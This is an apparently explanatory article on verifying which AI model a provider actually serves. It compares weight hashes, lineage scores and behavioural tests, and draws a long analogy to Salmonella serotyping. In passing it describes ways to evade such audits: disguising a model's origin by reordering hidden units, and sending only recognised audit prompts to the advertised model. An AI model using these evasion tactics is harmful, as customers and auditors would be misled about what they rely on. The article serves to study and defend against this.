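# Weight fingerprints and behavioural tests: verifying which AI model is deployed when the two disagree

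## What is being identified: stored weights, a served system and its behaviour

Most users of large language models send text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and returns an answer. The customer picks a model by name, pays the listed price and sends requests to an endpoint, the network address at which the provider offers the model under that name. Model verification means finding out whether the model behind an endpoint is the one the provider names. The auditor is whoever does this work, such as a customer, a regulator or a researcher who wants to repeat someone else's experiment.

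*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary reasons why a provider might run something other than what it advertises, including cost and congestion. A smaller model needs less of the expensive memory that holds its weights, the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine what a model computes. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, fill about 810 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the 70-billion-weight version. When one variant is overloaded, a provider may also send requests to a less busy one. Even if the motive is harmless, a customer who isn't told of the switch may publish benchmark scores for a model that never ran, or rely on safety tests of a different model from the one they are using.

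The question often arises with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because anyone with enough hardware can sell access to them. In October 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison page on the site ModelIndex, listed 31 providers for one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some entries gave the numerical precision at which the provider ran the model, but others left that field blank.

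An auditor can examine the weights, if given access, or the endpoint's outputs. A match in one does not guarantee a match in the other.

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the genetic sequence it carries, from its phenotype, the set of traits it shows. Expression links the two by determining whether and how a gene shows in the organism. A bacterium may carry an intact gene for a surface protein but make none of the protein because the gene is switched off. Two bacteria with different genes may also give the same result in a laboratory test. Microbiologists found both kinds of mismatch when they began to classify bacteria by gene sequence instead of by antibody reactions. By analogy, a model's stored weights are its genotype, its observable behaviour is its phenotype, and expression is the process that turns the weights into served behaviour. The analogy is loose in one way that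 matters to an auditor, because a bacterium's genome encodes most of the machinery that reads it, whereas a model's provider chooses the system that runs the weights and can change that system without changing the weights.

### From a file to an answer

A trained model is stored as files of numbers, plus a description of the architecture that arranges them into layers. To serve it, the provider loads the numbers into its processors' memory and must choose a precision at this step. More bits per number give finer values but use more memory. There is not always a "full-precision original" to compare with. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a setup guide for the widely used inference program vLLM, DeepSeek released that model's weights in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats, with a few parts at 16 bits. The guide labels the whole package "FP8". So when a host of that model advertises "fp8",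 a customer cannot tell from the label whether the host has compressed the weights or is running them as released.

A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chat model is designed to receive them in a particular layout. The chat template creates this layout by adding special markers to the user's message to show who is speaking and where the answer should start. The provider may also put a system prompt before the message, which is a standing instruction such as a persona or a list of forbidden subjects. The user usually sees neither the markers nor the system prompt. The model therefore processes more text than the user typed, and two providers with the same weights can feed them different inputs for the same question.

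From this input the model computes one score, $z_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The inference software turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 1$, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.016 at $T = 0.5$. The least likely token appears less than a fifth as often at the lower temperature, even though the weights are the same.

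Then the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, sometimes after discarding the unlikely ones, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

$$P(y|x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Because a model samples its answers at random, an endpoint serving the claimed model can give two different answers to the same question, so an auditor learns little from comparing single answers. The auditor needs to compare the distribution of answers, $P(y|x)$, which can be observed only through samples or through the token probabilities that some providers return with the text.

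The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user: inference software, hardware, chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and the routing rule that decides which model receives each request.

### What the common changes alter

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new data and can change every weight. LoRA, a variant that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, a rank 8 LoRA correction is the product of two thin matrices that together hold about 65,000 numbers. The developer can then add the correction to the original matrix, which produces an ordinary model file with no separate record of the correction. Pruning sets some weights to zero.

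Quantisation means storing or running weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. A simple 8-bit scheme rounds weights between −1 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/127, so a weight of 0.3000 becomes 0.2992. Each error is tiny, but billions of them carry through every layer and slightly change the final token probabilities.

Merging combines the weights of two models of the same shape. In the simplest case, each new weight is an average of the two originals, $\alpha w_A + (1-\alpha) w_B$. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's weights, even if it imitates the teacher's behaviour closely.

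A serving change does not alter the stored weights. Examples are editing the system prompt, correcting a mistake in the chat template, lowering the default temperature and moving to other hardware. Changing hardware can affect the output because processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and round at different points, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model produces.

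### Four meanings of "the same model"

A provider's claim that an endpoint runs a given model can mean at least four things, and much confusion in audits arises because auditors test one meaning and report another.

The narrowest meaning of "the same model" is that the stored weights are identical, bit for bit, to a published copy. Anyone who can read the file can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. This standard is brittle, because saving the same numbers in another file format produces a different file even though the model is exactly the same.

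Descent is a looser relation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) counts two sets of weights as related if they inherit from a common ancestor through steps such as fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation or a LoRA merge. An averaged merge has partial lineage. Models that began from separate random weights are unrelated, even when they share architecture, training data and outputs, so a student distilled into fresh weights does not descend from its teacher. The paper's lineage score, computed from the two sets of weights, is symmetric, so it can indicate shared ancestry, but other records are needed to establish which model came from which. Descent is also a weak assurance for most customers, because a model fine-tuned to drop its safety training is still a descendant of the original.

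A deployment has the same served configuration if it runs the stated weights at the stated precision in the stated serving stack. This is probably closest to what a paying customer has in mind. It is also the hardest to specify, because few providers publish every setting and users who reach the model through an endpoint cannot inspect any of them.

That leaves the output distribution, where the weights drop out of the definition altogether. Cai and colleagues write $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the probability that the specified model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for the probability that the endpoint does. The auditor chooses a distribution of test prompts, $\pi(x)$, and tests the null hypothesis

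$$H_0: P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim \pi(x)$$

against the alternative that the two differ for at least some of those prompts. The auditor needs samples from $P_{spec}$ for this, and gets them from a reference model, a trusted copy that the auditor runs or that a trusted provider hosts. Two error rates describe how good a test is. The false positive rate is the share of honest endpoints that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of substituted endpoints that it wrongly passes.

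Cai and colleagues label $H_0$ "Honest Provider", which is slightly misleading because $H_0$ is false if a provider loads exactly the right weights but adds one undisclosed sentence of system prompt, and true if the provider serves a perfect imitation. The hypothesis also depends on $\pi$. An endpoint may match the reference on every trivia question but differ on computer code, and an auditor who draws only trivia questions will miss the difference. Taken literally, $H_0$ has no tolerance, so even a rounding difference between two brands of processor is enough to make it false. In practice, an auditor has to decide how large a difference counts.

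Routing adds a complication, because one endpoint can have several models behind it. Cai and colleagues consider a provider who sends only a share $p$ of requests to the specified model and the rest to a substitute, whose output distribution is $P_{alt}$. The auditor then samples from a weighted average of the two distributions, which differs from the specified one by

$$P_{actual} - P_{spec} = (1-p)\,(P_{alt} - P_{spec})$$

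If a provider diverts one request in ten to another model, the auditor sees a tenth of the difference that full substitution would produce, but customers whose requests are diverted experience the full difference.

The table shows how the common changes affect each of the four meanings of "the same model". "Kept" means that the model is still the same in that sense after the change.

| Change | Exact file | Descent | Served configuration | Output distribution |
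|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers saved in another file format | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Hidden units reordered | Broken | Kept | Broken | Kept, apart from rounding |
| Quantisation | Broken, unless done at loading | Kept | Broken | Broken, often slightly |
| Fine-tuning or LoRA merge | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Pruning | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Averaging with another model | Broken | Partly kept | Broken | Broken |
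| Distillation into fresh weights | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken, more or less narrowly |
| New system prompt or chat template | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| New temperature or other sampling setting | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| New inference software or hardware | Kept | Kept | Broken | Usually broken by rounding alone |
| Some requests routed to another model | Broken for those requests | Depends on the other model | Broken | Broken in proportion |

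Hidden units are the intermediate values inside a layer. Swapping two of them, along with all the weights that lead in and out, changes the file but not the function, because every sum comes out the same. Thakur and Khoury treat this as a way of laundering a model, meaning disguising where its weights came from. Quantisation changes the stored file only if the provider saves the compressed version. Some inference software compresses the weights as it loads them, so the file on disk still matches its published hash but the numbers in memory no longer match the file. The table's entry for fine-tuning describes the distribution over all prompts. On prompts far from the new training data, the difference may be too small to detect with any practical number of samples.

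Changing the system prompt or sampling settings is the simplest way to make a system pass a weight check but fail a behavioural test. Reordering the hidden units has the opposite result if the auditor checks a hash, because it changes the stored weights but not the behaviour. A very good distilled student also passes the behavioural test and fails the hash check, and it fails a test of whether its weights were derived from the original model's.

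### DeepSeek's model names in 2026

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which model the name refers to. DeepSeek publishes weights and runs its own endpoints. It has changed what its model names refer to several times in 2026, each time by public announcement.

DeepSeek's price list, *Models & Pricing*, has used separate rows for "MODEL", the name a customer writes into a request, and "MODEL VERSION", the weights behind that name. At one point it paired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` with the version DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name dates from April, and on 31 July the company replaced the preview version behind it with one of the same architecture and size that it had "only re-post-trained". Post-training is the late stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The July update changed the exact weight file and the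 served configuration, and presumably the outputs. The two versions are almost certainly still related by descent, though if DeepSeek restarted from the same raw model, they are siblings rather than parent and child.

The change log also lists two names for one set of weights. After the April release, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` both pointed to `deepseek-v4-flash`, but only `deepseek-reasoner` had "thinking" mode on, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. An auditor testing the endpoints would have found two clearly different output distributions, even though one with access to the files would have found a single model.

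The September change went much further. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, retired V4-Flash, and announced that the names `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp` would "temporarily route to V4.1-Flash" for compatibility. The new model has a new architecture and 552 billion parameters (weights), while the hosting company Doubleword gives 284 billion for V4-Flash-0731. Software written in August with the old name kept working, but its answers now came from a model almost twice the size. The new model was not "the same model" in the senses of file, configuration or output, and very probably not in the sense of descent either. Thakur and Khoury's procedure would not produce a score for this pair, because it requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width.

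Five weeks later, on 17 October, DeepSeek (2026) changed the weights again when it put V4.1-Flash-1017 into service. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that customers kept using the name `deepseek-flash` at the same price. The September and October weights are separate downloads, and vLLM lists both. Two hosts could therefore truthfully advertise "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" while running different weights.

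DeepSeek planned a similar rerouting for its larger model, V4-Pro, but withdrew the plan. The Chinese technology outlet IT Home (IT之家, 2026) reports the sequence of announcements in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务*. On 9 September DeepSeek announced that all V4-Pro requests would go to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. On 10 September it set the switch for noon Beijing time on 14 September. On 11 September, citing user demand, it said it would keep serving V4-Pro after that date, with billing unchanged. DeepSeek's English release note of 10 September still described the abandoned plan in mid-November. In the days after 14 September, an auditor who relied only on that note to choose the reference model would have compared genuine V4-Pro answers with V4.1-Flash, found a large difference and wrongly accused the endpoint's operator of substitution.

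## What happened when laboratories replaced antibody tests with sequencing

*Salmonella* bacteria cause food poisoning and typhoid fever. Nearly all the strains that infect people belong to one species, *Salmonella enterica*, which microbiologists divide into more than 2,600 serotypes, or serovars, according to the molecules on the cell's surface. Health agencies count infections by serotype, and a sudden rise in one serotype can be the first sign of an outbreak. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Salmonella serotypes in the genomic era*, date the scheme to 1934, so a laboratory that changes its method risks breaking a record about 90 years long. For that reason laboratories moving from antibodies to DNA sequencing typed thousands of isolates both ways and published the disagreements. (An isolate is a pure culture grown from one sample.)

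### From a clump on a slide to a name

An antigen is a molecule that antibodies can bind to, and *Salmonella* serotyping uses two sorts. The O antigen is a chain of sugars at the outer end of lipopolysaccharide, which covers the cell's outer membrane. The H antigens are the proteins of the cell's flagella, the filaments it swims with. Many serotypes have genes for two flagellar proteins but build their flagella from only one at a time, switching occasionally. A full description of these serotypes therefore lists both proteins, as the "phase 1" and "phase 2" H antigens.

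In the traditional test, a technician mixes bacteria on a glass slide with antiserum, a serum containing antibodies to known antigens. If the cells have the matching antigen, the antibodies link them into visible clumps, a reaction called agglutination. The technician starts with sera that react to a whole group of antigens, then uses sera for single antigens, and identifies the O antigen before the H antigens. Some isolates need repeated growth in a soft medium before they make enough flagellar protein to test.

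The results make up an antigenic formula, with colons separating the O antigens, phase 1 and phase 2. The formula for serotype Typhimurium is 1,4,[5],12:i:1,2, where the square brackets mean that O factor 5 may be absent. The technician looks up the formula in an international catalogue, the White-Kauffmann-Le Minor scheme, to find the serotype's name. If the formula ends in 1,5 instead of 1,2, the isolate is serotype Lagos. If it ends in a dash, the isolate has no second phase, and microbiologists call it the monophasic variant of Typhimurium, which is also a common cause of disease.

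Serotyping Salmonella with antibodies can take up to three days of a trained person's time and requires more than 150 antisera, according to Mileto, Romano and colleagues (2025) in *Whole genome sequencing as a reliable alternative for Salmonella serotyping*. It also fails on "rough" isolates, which have lost their O antigen and clump with several unrelated antisera, so the technician cannot assign a serotype.

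### Three ways to get a serotype from DNA

A sequencing machine reads a genome as millions of short fragments, which software joins into longer stretches. Molecular serotyping assigns the serotype from the genes for the surface antigens instead of from antibody reactions. To do this, the program SeqSero extracts the *rfb* region, which holds the genes for building the O antigen, along with *fliC* and *fljB*, the genes for the phase 1 and phase 2 flagellar proteins. It compares each with a database of sequences whose antigens are known, writes an antigenic formula and looks up the serotype's name.

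*The Salmonella In Silico Typing Resource (SISTR)* (Yoshida, Kruczkiewicz and colleagues, 2016) introduced SISTR, which uses the same flagellar genes but only two genes from the *rfb* region, *wzx* and *wzy*. Those two genes identify a broad O group but not the individual O factors, so several serotypes may fit. To choose among them, SISTR compares 330 genes found across the species, finds the isolate's close relatives in a database, and picks the candidate serotype that is most common among those relatives.

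Seven-gene MLST (multilocus sequence typing) uses fragments of seven "housekeeping" genes, which serve the cell's basic functions, and does not use the antigen genes. Each fragment is 400 to 500 DNA letters long. Each known version of a fragment has a number, and the seven numbers together define a sequence type. The laboratory looks up which serotype most isolates of that sequence type have and assumes that the new isolate has it too. This infers serotype from relatedness, much like inferring a model's properties from a lineage score, and it works as long as related isolates have the same surface antigens.

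### 813 isolates typed both ways

In *The Validation and Implications of Using Whole Genome Sequencing as a Replacement*, Yachison, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) used SISTR, SeqSero and MLST to retype 813 isolates that Canada's national reference laboratory had already typed with antisera. The panel included 20 isolates from each of Canada's 20 most frequently reported serotypes, 92 that were rare, hard to distinguish or untypeable, and 321 from an earlier international collection of human, animal and environmental samples.

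Instead of scoring each result as right or wrong, they used four categories:

| Result | Meaning | SISTR | SeqSero | MLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Same serotype as the antibody test | 729 (89.7%) | 440 (54.1%) | 633 (77.9%) |
| Inconclusive | Several possible serotypes, or a partial answer with nothing wrong in it | 9 (1.1%) | 244 (30.0%) | 52 (6.4%) |
| Incongruent | Differs from the antibody test because the isolate carries an antigen gene that it does not express | 33 (4.1%) | 33 (4.1%) | 33 (4.1%) |
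| Incorrect | Wrong serotype | 42 (5.2%) | 96 (11.8%) | 95 (11.7%) |

Yachison and colleagues count the first three rows together as "successful", which gives totals of 94.8% for SISTR, 88.2% for SeqSero and 88.3% for MLST. SeqSero and MLST have almost the same total, but SeqSero gave no single answer for nearly a third of the isolates, while MLST usually gave one. The paper discloses that four of its twelve authors had helped to develop SISTR, but SISTR's lead in the "incorrect" row is too large to attribute to generous scoring.

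Many of the incorrect results came from errors in reading the DNA. Before sequencing, the laboratory filtered out DNA fragments shorter than 500 letters. The *rfb* region tended to break into shorter pieces than that, so the filter often removed it. SISTR then reported no O antigen, or matched a similar *wzy* gene elsewhere in the genome and reported the wrong O group. Other errors came from nearly identical flagellar genes and from gaps in the databases. A laboratory therefore has to rule out measurement error in the genetic test before it attributes a disagreement to biology.

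### Genes that are carried but silent

The 33 incongruent isolates consist of 7 monophasic isolates and 26 rough ones, and the mechanisms differ.

The panel had 41 monophasic isolates, meaning that the antibody test found only one flagellar antigen in each. Seven of them still carried *fljB*, the gene for the second antigen, but mutations in the DNA that controls switching between the phases kept the cells from making the phase 2 protein. Earlier studies had found various mutations with this effect, from single-letter changes to the insertion of the mobile DNA element IS*26*. Software correctly detects *fljB* in such isolates, so it adds the phase 2 antigen to the formula and reports the two-phase parent serotype, while the antiserum test correctly finds no phase 2 protein.

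The fault in a rough isolate can lie in many different genes. A cell needs many enzymes to make the sugars of the O antigen, join them and move them to the surface, and losing one enzyme can be enough to stop the process. Yachison and colleagues found small changes, frameshifts (insertions or deletions that garble the rest of a gene) and whole-gene deletions in their 26 rough isolates, with no single mutation common to all of them. SISTR can still recognise *wzx* and *wzy* if the mutation is in another gene, and it produced a complete serotype for 96% of the rough isolates, compared with 85% for MLST and 54% for SeqSero.

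Rough isolates also occur outside the Canadian panel. In *Salmonella's lost phenotype*, Wenderlein, Stroehlein and colleagues (2026) examined 12,166 isolates that Germany's reference laboratory had collected from animals, food and the environment between 2019 and 2023. They found 614 rough isolates (5.0%) across 46 serotypes. To check whether the rough isolates were related, they grouped the sequenced isolates of the six most common serotypes using about 3,000 genes. In the finer of their two groupings, the largest group made up entirely of rough isolates had four members. Roughness seems to arise repeatedly by chance within ordinary lineages, so an isolate's ancestry is a poor guide to whether it still has its O antigen.

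In human blood typing, mistaking a silent gene for a working one could harm a patient. RhD-positive people have a protein called D on their red blood cells, which RhD-negative people lack. Most RhD-negative people of European descent have no *RHD* gene, so a DNA test that only checks for the gene types them correctly. But many RhD-negative people of African descent carry a copy of *RHD* disabled by a 37-letter duplication and a premature stop signal, and the same test would wrongly type them as positive. A woman mistyped this way might receive RhD-positive blood, or miss the injection that protects RhD-negative women during pregnancy. Her immune system could then make antibodies against D, which can destroy the red cells of an RhD-positive fetus in a later pregnancy.

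Blood typing has a good fix, because one known defect accounts for much of the problem and a DNA test can look for that defect directly. The rough trait in *Salmonella* is harder to detect from sequence because many different mutations can cause it. Wenderlein and colleagues report that software to do this is still in development.

### Ancestry can miss a trait

Typhimurium shows most clearly what an inference from ancestry can get wrong. Leaving out the 33 incongruent isolates, the Canadian panel contained 39 Typhimurium isolates. MLST identified all 39. It also gave the name Typhimurium to 21 isolates that were something else, so 21 of its 60 Typhimurium calls, or 35%, were wrong. (The paper has a column headed "sensitivity", but by the paper's own counts that column holds positive predictive values, the share of a tool's calls that were right. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that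 a tool finds, and here MLST found every one.)

Yachison and colleagues trace the false calls to the monophasic variant of Typhimurium. The variant lacks the second flagellar protein, but this loss doesn't change the seven housekeeping genes that MLST compares. Both Typhimurium and the variant occur in sequence type 19, and MLST calls every isolate of that type Typhimurium because most of those in the database are. SISTR, which examines the flagellar gene *fljB*, made only 3 false Typhimurium calls. SeqSero made none, but it failed to identify 13 of the 39 true Typhimurium isolates.

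The mechanism behind the false calls carries over to other settings, but the 35% figure depends on the mix of isolates. Yachison and colleagues deliberately included many isolates of both serotypes. The same method would produce far fewer false calls in a region where the monophasic variant is rare.

Conversely, distant relatives can have the same surface. Serotype Newport has three distinct lineages. Serotype Kentucky has two, according to Deng and colleagues. One is common in American poultry, and the other is a multidrug-resistant line associated with human infections elsewhere. An antibody test labels both Kentucky, so a doctor or an outbreak investigator needs the DNA to tell them apart.

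Ancestry can even reveal a trait that the antigen genes miss. Serotype Gallinarum, which causes disease in poultry, cannot swim and does not express its flagellar gene. But it carries the same flagellar gene as Enteritidis, one of the most common causes of human *Salmonella* infection, and a laboratory that works from the genes gives both serotypes the same antigenic formula. SeqSero2S, a successor to SeqSero described by Deng and colleagues, can therefore report "Gallinarum or Enteritidis". The seven-gene sequence type then helps to separate them, because known Gallinarum strains belong to types 78 and 92.

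### Is an incongruent result an error?

Yachison and colleagues argue that incongruent results are not mistakes. In their view, sequencing changes the meaning of "serotype" from the antigens a bacterium displays to the antigen genes it carries, and an isolate with a silent *fljB* does carry the gene. This seems right for the core cases, because they found *fljB* in the seven monophasic isolates and damage in the *rfb* region of the rough ones.

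The problem is how the results were counted. Yachison and colleagues classed every rough isolate as incongruent, whatever the software returned. MLST gave no serotype for about four of the 26, yet those still count towards its "successful" total. One MLST result contradicted an H antigen that the antibody test had detected, which is an ordinary error. Because MLST never examines *fljB*, it can return "Typhimurium" for two monophasic isolates, performing no better on one than on the other, and have one scored as incongruent because the silent gene is still there and the other as incorrect because the gene is gone.

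Whether the new definition is acceptable also depends on how the result will be used. European law requires control measures when certain serotypes, including Enteritidis and Typhimurium, are found in poultry flocks. A rough isolate has no serotype under the antibody test, so the measures do not apply to it, but sequencing may identify the same isolate as Enteritidis. Wenderlein and colleagues point out that the choice of method can therefore decide what happens to a flock, while the evidence on whether rough strains are less dangerous is mixed. They recommend using the serotype identified by sequencing because roughness arises sporadically, so a flock with one rough isolate probably also carries normal bacteria of the same serotype, which more sampling would find.

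For someone who needs to know what is on the cell surface, the 33 results are wrong, and counting them as errors lowers SISTR's success rate from 94.8% to 90.8%. Yachison and colleagues partly agree. They consider sequencing unsuitable for finding all monophasic or rough isolates, and ask laboratories to record the method and software version used for each result. "Change of definition" is a fair description only when that record is kept, because otherwise a reader who sees "Typhimurium" can be misled into assuming that the isolate has a second flagellar antigen.

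American agencies have since gone further and changed the scheme to suit sequencing. Deng and colleagues, who include staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, merged 58 serotypes into others and provisionally removed 178, many because nobody knows which DNA sequence corresponds to the antigen. Their software reports an isolate with a silent *fljB* as the parent serotype. They say that genetic methods cannot currently reproduce the whole antibody-based scheme, and argue that they no longer need to, because sequencing distinguishes strains far more finely than serotypes do. European regulations still treat slide agglutination as the reference method.

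### The antibody test makes mistakes too

All these percentages are calculated as if the antibody result were correct. Yachison and colleagues cite worldwide quality surveys from 2000 to 2007, in which laboratories identified an average of 82% of test strains correctly, as support for switching to sequencing. This support is weaker than it looks because the 82% is an average over laboratories of very different quality, while the 813 isolates had all been through one accredited reference laboratory, and because SISTR's 94.8% includes the inconclusive and incongruent results.

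Good laboratories now do much better than 82%. *EURL-Salmonella Proficiency Test Typing 2024* (Jacobs-Reitsma, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 national laboratories in the European Union's test named 632 of 640 strains correctly, or 98.8%, nearly all of them using antisera. Fifteen laboratories still used a DNA test to confirm the monophasic Typhimurium strain. An error rate of 1% or 2% in the reference still matters when the new method's apparent error rate is only 5%, because even a perfect new method would be marked wrong whenever the reference was wrong.

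Repeating the test is the easiest way to find out which result is wrong. Cooper, Low and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Whole Genome Sequence-Based Predictions of Salmonella Serotype*, applied the four categories to 111 isolates from Canadian chicken and got full matches for 87.4% with SeqSero2 and 89.2% with SISTR. They also compared resistance genes with laboratory tests of antibiotic resistance. A few isolates carried a resistance gene but had tested as sensitive, as they would if the gene were silent. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the sensitivity tests, the discrepancies disappeared, which showed that the genes were working and the first tests had been wrong.

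Three other isolates resisted an antibiotic although no software found a gene to explain it. A database contains only the causes of resistance that someone has already discovered, so a European Food Safety Authority panel judged that laboratories still needed to test resistance directly (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2019, *Whole genome sequencing and metagenomics for outbreak investigation, source attribution*).

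The 2025 validation by Mileto and colleagues, from a hospital in Pavia, Italy, covered 282 isolates. Antisera and sequencing both produced a result for 248 and agreed on 236 of those, or 95%. In eight of the 12 disagreements, SISTR gave the antigens but no serotype name, which Yachison and colleagues would have called inconclusive. In a ninth, SeqSero2 matched the antisera and SISTR did not. Neither program returned the name that the antisera gave for only three isolates.

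Sequencing also gave a result for the other 34 isolates, which the hospital could not type with antisera because the cells clumped by themselves, did not react, or needed a serum it did not have. Mileto and colleagues describe these 34 as correctly typed, which may well be true, but there was no antibody result to compare them with. The two programs mostly gave the same results, but both rely on much the same genes from the same sequencing run, so a fault in the run could cause errors in both.

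### What carries over to AI models, and what does not

Several of these situations have counterparts in AI. A monophasic isolate with a silent *fljB* resembles an endpoint that loads the right weights but serves them in a way that suppresses some of their behaviour. The false Typhimurium calls resemble the mistake of inferring a model's behaviour from its descent alone. The two Kentucky lineages are like two models with separate origins that an auditor cannot tell apart by their answers to a given set of questions. As with rough isolates, a single symptom may not have a single signature, since many different faults in a serving stack can make a model's answers worse in similar ways.

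The four categories also carry over, but separating incongruent results from incorrect ones requires more than the test result. Yachison and colleagues could do it because they could see in the bacterium's DNA that the gene was present. Someone with only the antibody result would know that the isolate lacked a phase 2 antigen, but not whether it had lost the gene or stopped expressing it.

Most auditors of AI models are in that position because they do not have the weights, whereas a laboratory has the isolate. If the deployed model's answers differ from the reference model's, the auditor usually cannot tell whether the provider is running the right weights with an unusual system prompt, which would be incongruent, or a different model, which would be incorrect.

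Another difference, probably the most serious, is motive. Mutations arise whether or not anyone is testing, so an error rate measured on 813 isolates is a reasonable guide to the next thousand from a similar source. A provider who has substituted a cheaper model wants to pass the audit, and might recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the advertised model. A false positive rate measured on honest endpoints is very little help in estimating how often such a provider will pass.

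Microbiologists also know which genes produce which antigens, at least for the common serotypes. Nobody has a comparable table linking a language model's weights to its behaviour, so an auditor with a full copy of the weights generally has to run the model to find out how it will answer a question about medicine or whether it will refuse a dangerous request.

Running a model is easy, however, for anyone who has the weights and enough hardware. An auditor with both can generate thousands of answers, then change only the chat template or the numerical precision and generate them again. A microbiologist who wants to know which of several mutations silenced a gene has to engineer and grow new bacteria. But a customer without the weights can question an endpoint only as it is today, while a laboratory can keep an isolate in a freezer and test it again years later, as the Pavia hospital has done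 with its archive. If the provider changed the model last night, the customer can study the old one only through answers that somebody saved.

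## Checking the weights: hashes and lineage scores

An auditor who can read a provider's model files can check them without running the model. A cryptographic hash can be used to check whether the files are exact copies of published ones. If they are not, a lineage score can indicate whether the weights share an ancestor with published weights.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. Developers usually split a large model into many files, so the auditor hashes each one and compares the results with the developer's published list. If every hash matches, the auditor's copy of the weights is identical to the developer's.

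This comparison is only as trustworthy as the list, because someone who breaks into a download site can replace the model and the hashes together. To guard against this, a developer can sign the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key approved exactly those files. It does not show how the developer trained the weights, whether the model is safe, or which weights an endpoint has loaded. Checking the loaded weights requires attestation, a hardware-signed statement of the code and weights in use. The list should also cover the chat template and configuration files, because hashes of the weight files alone would not reveal a change to them.

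A mismatch is much less informative than a match. Flipping one bit in one weight changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, and so does swapping in an unrelated model. Even light fine-tuning or requantisation therefore breaks the match. If two people quantise the same model with different tools, their files will normally match neither the original nor each other.

An auditor can sometimes explain a mismatch by repeating the conversion. If a provider says it converted a published 16-bit model to 4 bits, the auditor can run the same version of the same tool on the published files, with the same settings, and hash the output. This works when the tool always produces the same bytes from the same input. Repeating fine-tuning is rarely practical, because the auditor would need the training data, the order of the examples and hardware that rounds the same way.

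Many models have no trustworthy record of where they came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, named no parent model. The site does not verify the parents that uploaders do name. When the record is missing or unverified, the remaining evidence of ancestry is in the weights.

### From two sets of weights to one score

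The obvious way to compare two models is to write out their weights as two lists and compute the cosine between them. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the lists are proportional, and a cosine near 0 means they have no overall resemblance. Direct comparison easily finds most fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. But it can fail if someone reorders the hidden units.

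Take a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

$$W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $W_{in}$ holds the weights leading into one hidden unit, and the matching column of $W_{out}$ holds the weights leading out of it. Swapping the two units gives

$$W_{in}' = \begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out}' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

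The layer still computes the same function, but the cosine between the old and new $W_{in}$ is only 22/30, or 0.73. In a real model, which has thousands of hidden units per layer, the drop is far larger. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of Llama-2-7B-chat, its cosine with the base model fell by 0.993, to almost zero.

Their own score starts from the product of the two matrices, which they call the branch product:

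$$M = W_{out}W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\5&8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the swapped matrices gives the same $M$, and so does any other reordering of the hidden units. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders them, the new product is $W_{out}P^{\top}PW_{in}$, and $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves $M$ unchanged. $M$ leaves out the nonlinear function that a real layer applies to its hidden units, so it does not describe everything the layer computes, but it only has to preserve a pattern that descendants inherit.

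The next step is to remove a pattern that unrelated models also have. In modern language models, each layer, or block, has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. Training with these connections tends to produce the pattern, a concentration of $M$ along its diagonal. Thakur and Khoury trained 24-layer image classifiers with and without residual connections. Using only the diagonals, they correctly matched every input matrix to its output matrix with the connections and 3% without them. They suggest that the pattern develops because the two matrices learn a single correction together, but they describe this as a plausible mechanism, not a proven cause.

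To remove the shared pattern, they subtract the part of $M$ that is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

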